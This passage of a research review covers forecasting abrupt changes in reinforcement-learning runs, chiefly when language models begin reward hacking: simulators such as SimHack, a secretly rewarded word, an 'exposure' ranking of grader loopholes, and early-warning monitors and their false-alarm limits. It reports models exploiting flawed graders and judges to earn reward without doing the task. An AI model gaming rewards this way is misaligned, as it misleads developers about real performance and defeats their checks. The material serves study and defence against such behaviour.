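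The indicator also depends on the units in which the network stores its internal state. In a two-coordinate example from the paper, multiplying one coordinate by 3 lowers the indicator from 50% to 10% without changing any prediction. A corrected version removes this effect. Within most runs, the corrected version rose and fell with landing performance, but Smolyanskiy and Shock noticed this afterward and have not tested the corrected version as an alarm.

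The failure most likely came from measuring prediction error on recorded human landings, where it kept improving while the planner got worse. The planner flew the spacecraft for hundreds of steps on its own, and a statistic computed from human flights need not reflect what happens during those steps. Tests of the planner did not separate the runs either. For example, for an upcoming crash worth −100, the models predicted between −7 and −10 in every run, healthy or not. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the planner has to be tested in the environment itself. Wang's rule had an advantage here because all three of its signs come from the agent's own episodes.

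### Identical settings, different outcomes

Even the agent's own behavior may show little sign of collapse early in a run. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes training in which a language model rewards itself. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training reinforces the attempts that agree with it. Accuracy often improves at first, but the model may later give the same answer to every problem, so that its reward approaches the maximum while accuracy falls. An earlier study found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to this failure.

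Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers each. The log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of the first answer and the model answers three times, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The update is positive when p is above one half and negative below it, so training on each problem reinforces whichever answer is already more likely. Only 1/N of the training updates uᵢ, the parameter specific to problem i, while every problem updates v.

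Suppose that half the problems prefer each answer and chance pushes v slightly to one side. While the problems are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79, that push grows. Once they are confident, it shrinks. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, so the push has more time to grow. By the end of the undecided period it has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = λ²N ln(F* / F₀)

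F₀ is the size of the update at the start and F* its value at the edge of the undecided range, about 0.096. For λ = 0.1 and problems that start out 62% sure of their answer, F₀ is 0.058, and the formula gives:

| Number of problems | Growth of a chance push |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 times |
| 250 | 3.6 times |
| 500 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 170 times |

In Ding's simulations, half the runs collapsed when Λ was about 2.6, a 13-fold growth. At these settings the critical number of problems was 536. Ding then compared runs with 584 problems that differed only in the random draws of problems and answers. Only some collapsed, and the outcome was decided within about the first 100 epochs.

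Near the critical number, no measurement taken before training can identify which runs will collapse. The settings determine only the probability of collapse, which is one half at the critical number itself. An alarm can work only after chance has pushed a run clearly toward one outcome, and it must sound before the model's answers to the problems become confident, because by then the shared answer is fixed.

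The balanced state also starts unstable and becomes stable as the model becomes confident on the problems, which is the reverse of what critical slowing down assumes. Its recovery therefore doesn't slow before a collapse. The useful warning sign is a shift common to the answers that keeps growing, much as in an escape from a saddle. Reward rises whether or not a run collapses, though it rises faster in runs that do.

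Ding tested the theory on a small transformer that had to decide which of two sums was larger. Measurements of the network before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87, but they underestimated how often collapse occurred. For one set of networks the theory predicted almost no growth, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Such errors arise partly because the strength of the sharing changes as a network learns.

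An alarm that tracks the balance of answers across problems can miss a collapse. Ding also tried a training bonus that keeps this balance even. The bonus prevented the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

Wang saw a comparable split in a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter agent that got no reward for its predictions and instead learned to write correct ones from examples as an extra task. One seed's success rate fell to zero within 20 steps and stayed there. A second seed was at zero from step 20 to step 30 but recovered and ended at 72%. The third reached 72% and then collapsed around step 85. An alarm triggered by the first zero would have been right about the first seed and wrong about the second. Wang's combined rule does not cover this kind of collapse, because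 the episodes did not reach their maximum length.

### From collapse to a change of strategy

Wang's rule recognizes features of one particular failure, so it would probably miss a change to a better strategy. For example, it correctly gave no warning in the run where success jumped from 28% to 59% between about steps 65 and 72. Entropy had fallen to 0.04 before the jump, about as it might before a collapse, so entropy alone could at most have suggested that some change was coming. In two other seeds of the same recipe, the jump came at about step 25 and step 100.

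A new strategy could also move the MEI, but in the opposite direction from a collapse. One example is again a single choice between strategies A and B, with 16 rollouts and B spreading from a share near zero.

| Share of B | Average index |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.8 |
| 1% | 13.7 |
| 5% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 13.7 |

An alarm triggered by a rise in the index would go off only after B had taken over. The operator could see the index fall when B had 5% of the rollouts, but only by computing it for that one choice. Over a whole answer, thousands of other tokens would dilute the fall, as they dilute entropy. Feature rank is even less promising, because an agent can switch from one competent strategy to another without losing the ability to tell situations apart.

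Wang's collapsing and healthy runs followed different recipes, so an alarm could score well just by detecting which recipe was used. But near Ding's critical number, the same recipe produces both outcomes. To test a warning of strategy shifts, an experimenter could look for settings at which about half the runs switch within the training budget, for example by varying how easily the agent discovers the new strategy. The settings would then not predict the outcome, and the runs that did not switch could be used to measure a fair false-alarm rate.

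## Forecasting the onset of reward hacking

Reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task, often starts as a rare behavior and becomes the usual one, which makes it a behavioral transition. A developer who knows of a loophole can define the new strategy before training and count how often it appears in each batch of rollouts, but this detects hacking only after it has begun. Deng and colleagues tried to forecast the switch before training, using only the starting model and the training recipe, which includes the order of the training problems and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

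The forecast is a distribution of onset steps. If hacks never make up half of the rollouts in a run, the last step counts as its onset.

### How the simulator works

SimHack ignores the network's weights. For each training prompt, here a coding problem, it keeps only the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. It then works in five steps:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the model on each prompt before reinforcement learning begins.
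2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next training step, and draw outcomes at random. A prompt with a 1% chance of a hack produces at least one in 16 rollouts about 15% of the time.
3. Weight each outcome as the training algorithm would. GRPO scores a rollout against other attempts at the same prompt, so a rewarded hack counts for nearly 4 if the other 15 attempts fail, and for about 0.6 if 12 of the 16 earn the reward.
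4. Update the log-odds of correct answers and hacks on every prompt. Fitted numbers describe how strongly a hack or a correct answer on one prompt affects the others. Part of the rule amplifies or shrinks the changes that training has already made, and the rest adds new ones.
5. Continue to the end of the recipe, then repeat the whole simulation, 100 times in the main test.

Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to a few real reference runs, choosing the parameter values that made the observed outcomes most probable. The learning rate scales the update in step 4 and the number of rollouts is used in step 2, so a developer can simulate learning rates and rollout counts that the reference runs did not use.

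### How accurate the forecasts were

The full dataset contains 325 runs under 33 recipes, covering two loopholes and two models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator on ten runs of the smaller model, all under one recipe, and used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model. Each of the eight had ten real runs with different seeds, which were not used to fit the simulator.

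They compared the forecasts with a demanding alternative, training five times with the target recipe itself. They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two halves, predicted the onsets in one half from the simulator and, separately, from the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss on the early onset that 80% of runs outlast | 7.9% | 8.3% |
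| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulator can forecast more accurately than real runs because five runs are a small sample. If the test had used averages instead of medians, a forecast equal to the average of all ten runs would have had exactly half the error of the five-run estimate. SimHack's error is also about half, so it did roughly as well as a developer who had trained with the recipe ten times.

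SimHack's advantage nearly disappears for the early onset, which matters most to a developer deciding when a run is no longer safe to leave alone. It predicted the early onset better on four recipes and worse on three, with overestimates counted four times as much as underestimates.

Both methods had zero error on the eighth recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and every run was therefore assigned the last step as its onset. Without this recipe, the errors in the median are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator apparently got this recipe right, but one example can't establish a false-alarm rate.

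The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities takes about a million rollouts (1,024 for each of 992 problems), as many as 17 average runs in the dataset. This sampling involves no weight updates, though, and one estimate can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model.

### Choosing a safer order of problems

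Once fitted, the simulator can screen training recipes on an ordinary processor. Deng and colleagues simulated various prompt orders, picked four hand-designed ones with late predicted onsets, and trained with them. They also trained with a random order and with orders that put the easiest, the most hack-prone or the least hack-prone problems first. Under the four chosen orders, onset came 96.6% later on average, measured in training steps, and the share of correct answers without hacking before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across the eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

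The paper reports real training only for the hand-designed orders that the simulator favored, so the comparison can't separate the simulator's contribution from that of the designs. The result also concerns delaying the onset of reward hacking, so a developer would still have to stop the run in time.

Putting the easiest problems first, a common practice, made reward hacking begin earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the hard problems to the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. Using more rollouts per problem also made hacking begin earlier.

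### Does the starting rate predict the onset?

The onset of reward hacking depends partly on chance. In ten runs that used the same recipe and put the least hack-prone problems first, the median onset of five runs differed from that of the other five by 45% on average. Deng and colleagues also found that the model's hacking rate before training does not determine the onset.

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026), Prime Intellect, a company that runs training infrastructure, reported that the starting rate is informative. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, then repeated this with words of different starting frequency. The third column of the table assumes that a word's log-odds rise by a constant amount per step, as for a rare strategy under the replicator dynamics. That amount is fitted to the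 most common word.

| Share of stories with the word before training | Expected appearances per step, at 128 stories | Steps to half, constant growth | Steps to half, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.47% | 0.6 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.31% | 0.4 | 26 | 45 |
| 0.16% | 0.2 | 29 | more than 100 |

The rule predicts the second word exactly but fails for later words. A word that appears less than once per step gets no reinforcement in most steps, so much of the run passes between its appearances. The lowest rates are also uncertain. They match 3, 2 and 1 appearances in a sample of 640, and if that was the sample size, the differences between them are not statistically significant.

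Prime Intellect also showed that the starting rate is not enough to predict onset. Using a different hidden word and identical prompts, the company varied only how the visible task was scored. The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible, after 47 to 51 steps when the model already had full marks, and after 77 steps when the model could still improve gradually.

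### What else sets the onset

The disagreement shrinks once the starting rate is combined with how often a hack pays. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied training in which a second language model, the judge, decides whether a math answer is correct. Such judges accept some kinds of worthless answer. For each of 14 kinds, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it, and defined

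exposure = rollouts per step × starting rate × acceptance rate

A hack's exposure is the expected number of times it earns a reward per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, a hack that appears in 1% of rollouts and succeeds 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. A hack that appears in 3% of rollouts and succeeds 40% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, so it should take hold first.

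Lyu and colleagues varied the starting rates independently of the judge by mixing different amounts of worthless answers into a short round of fine-tuning. They counted hacking as having begun once the share of outputs exploiting one weakness had risen by five percentage points at two checks in a row, a much earlier threshold than hacking in half of all rollouts.

Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first hack to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest starting rate in only two. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, with a rank correlation of −0.84, compared with −0.51 for the starting rate alone. Six further runs, each with two planted hacks, tested predictions recorded before training. Exposure correctly predicted which hack would take hold first in all six, and every onset fell within the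 forecast window.

Hacking also took hold more often on harder problems, in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted hacks and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, a successful hack may be the only rewarded attempt in its group, so the update strongly reinforces it, as in step 3 of SimHack.

Prime Intellect's model hacked its reward even on easy tasks, probably because its reward worked differently from the one Lyu and colleagues used. The hidden word earned a bonus on top of the visible score, so when every answer had full marks, only the word could raise the reward. Lyu and colleagues' judge gave the same reward for a correct answer as for an accepted hack, so the model had little to gain from hacking where most of its answers were already correct.

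Exposure should be used to rank hacks within one recipe rather than to compare recipes, because it doesn't give a universal safety threshold. In the main runs, no hack with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, yet Prime Intellect's rare words took off at 0.2 to 0.6 appearances per step. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, so each reward probably changed the model much more. The models and onset rules also differed.

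Theory gives another reason why a policy that hacks more can take longer to reach onset. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed an idealized version of training without sampling noise. Let q be the share of hacks among the answers that the grader accepts. The log-odds of q rise in proportion to

L + qD

D measures how differently hacks and correct answers change the weights, and it is never negative. L, the leakage, is positive if updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. If D = 1 and L = −0.05, the hacked share grows only when it is already above 5%, so a share of 4% would shrink. If L were positive, the share would grow even from 0.1%. L and D change as the model learns, so the formula gives only the direction at one moment. When hacks are rare, that direction depends almost entirely on L.

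*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence that fits this account. The study added a known bias to a judge in eight settings, such as a bonus for a certain tone, and measured whether the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps. Six settings led to hacking, with onset between step 68 and step 478. Onset generally came earlier when the feature did accompany good answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over those six settings. In one setting, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset earlier, from step 133 to step 70.

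In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bias. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the rewarded feature and expect that a longer run would have led to hacking, but did not test this. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack but does not make it safe, and its rarest word had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Under the half-share rule, that run would also count as having no transition. A forecast that a recipe is safe therefore applies only up to a stated number of steps.

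### A forecast before the run or a signal during it

A simulation made before training can rank recipes, but predicting which of ten seeds will hack early takes a signal from the run itself. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested such a signal on coding models whose grader had known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed grader but failed the full tests, and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it and why. Their score is the share of these solutions for which the model answered all three questions correctly.

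The score passed 0.35 around step 124, and hacking reached a quarter of the rollouts in two consecutive checks around step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those with a high score averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. This is better evidence of early warning than most signals have, but Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the data and report no false-alarm rate.

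One of their experiments shows how a false alarm could arise. At about step 180, they switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the full tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding after hacking had almost stopped. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking returned to a quarter of the rollouts in 22 steps, whereas it had first taken 164 steps to reach that level. The score seems to measure the model's ability to hack rather than how often it hacks, which depends on the reward.

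Prime Intellect's measurements give a less useful signal because it comes too late to act on. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word. This matches the formula p(1 − p), which peaks when p, the share of responses containing the word, is 50%.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by restarting the simulation from the behavior measured at a checkpoint. Some of the chance discoveries that make seeds differ would already have happened by then, so the forecast should narrow. Deng and colleagues tested only forecasts made before training.

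### Hacks that nobody has named

SimHack needs reference runs on the same pool of prompts as the target run. Its rule uses values fitted separately for each prompt, so it has no values for new problems. The tests cover only coding tasks and two small models.

A harder requirement is that someone must recognize a hack. Deng and colleagues labeled each rollout using a rule for the known loophole and a fuller set of tests. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer needs outside information of this kind. If a grader accepts an answer, the model gets the same reward and the same update whether the answer is right or wrong, so the training logs are identical. A monitor that uses only those logs must raise its alarm equally often in both cases, so its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate.

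A developer with an independent check can count hacks without identifying their type, because any answer that the training grader accepts and the check rejects is a hack. If reviewers audit 100 accepted answers per step, they will find about one hack per step once hacks make up 1% of accepted answers. Counting hacks this way broadens the hacking category in a simulator, but the simulator still needs a starting rate and examples of how hacking grows. A rule fitted on small models can't describe a hack that only a larger model discovers.

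The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would produce hacks too rare to observe. It started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to a hack, counted how often a hack followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, but their trend over the first three checkpoints separated the hacks that later became common from the rest, with an AUC of 1.00 on 16 cases. The group calls this test too easy because it mostly distinguished a model trained on examples of hacking from models that were not. The early hacks also looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of them followed reasoning that contained no word associated with cheating, so a search for such reasoning would miss them.

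Other methods look for unfamiliar behavior directly. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent runs and shows a human reviewer the behaviors that are much more common in one group. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates. The researchers then found that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In the rubric study, an agent read finished training logs without being told which bias the judge had. The better version of this agent estimated when hacking began to within 20 steps on average. All six logs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

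These methods find a behavior that has already appeared. To forecast one, a developer could search for kinds of worthless answer that the grader accepts, measure how often the starting model produces each, and rank them by exposure. This ranking would predict only the first hack to take hold. Lyu and colleagues ran four tests in which they planted a common hack beside a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the rarer hack overtook the initial winner by step 300, although its exposure before training was below 1.92, the lowest at which any hack took hold in the main runs.

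For hacks missing from every list, the remaining guide is the record of unexpected hacks in past runs. A developer could independently audit a set of reference runs and record the step at which hacks of any kind first appeared in more than half of the rollouts. If 4 of 20 runs had reached that point by step 200, a similar run would have an estimated 20% risk of reaching it by then, with a 95% range of about 6% to 44%. The estimate would not predict what form the hack would take, and it would apply only to runs with a similar model, grader and set of problems.
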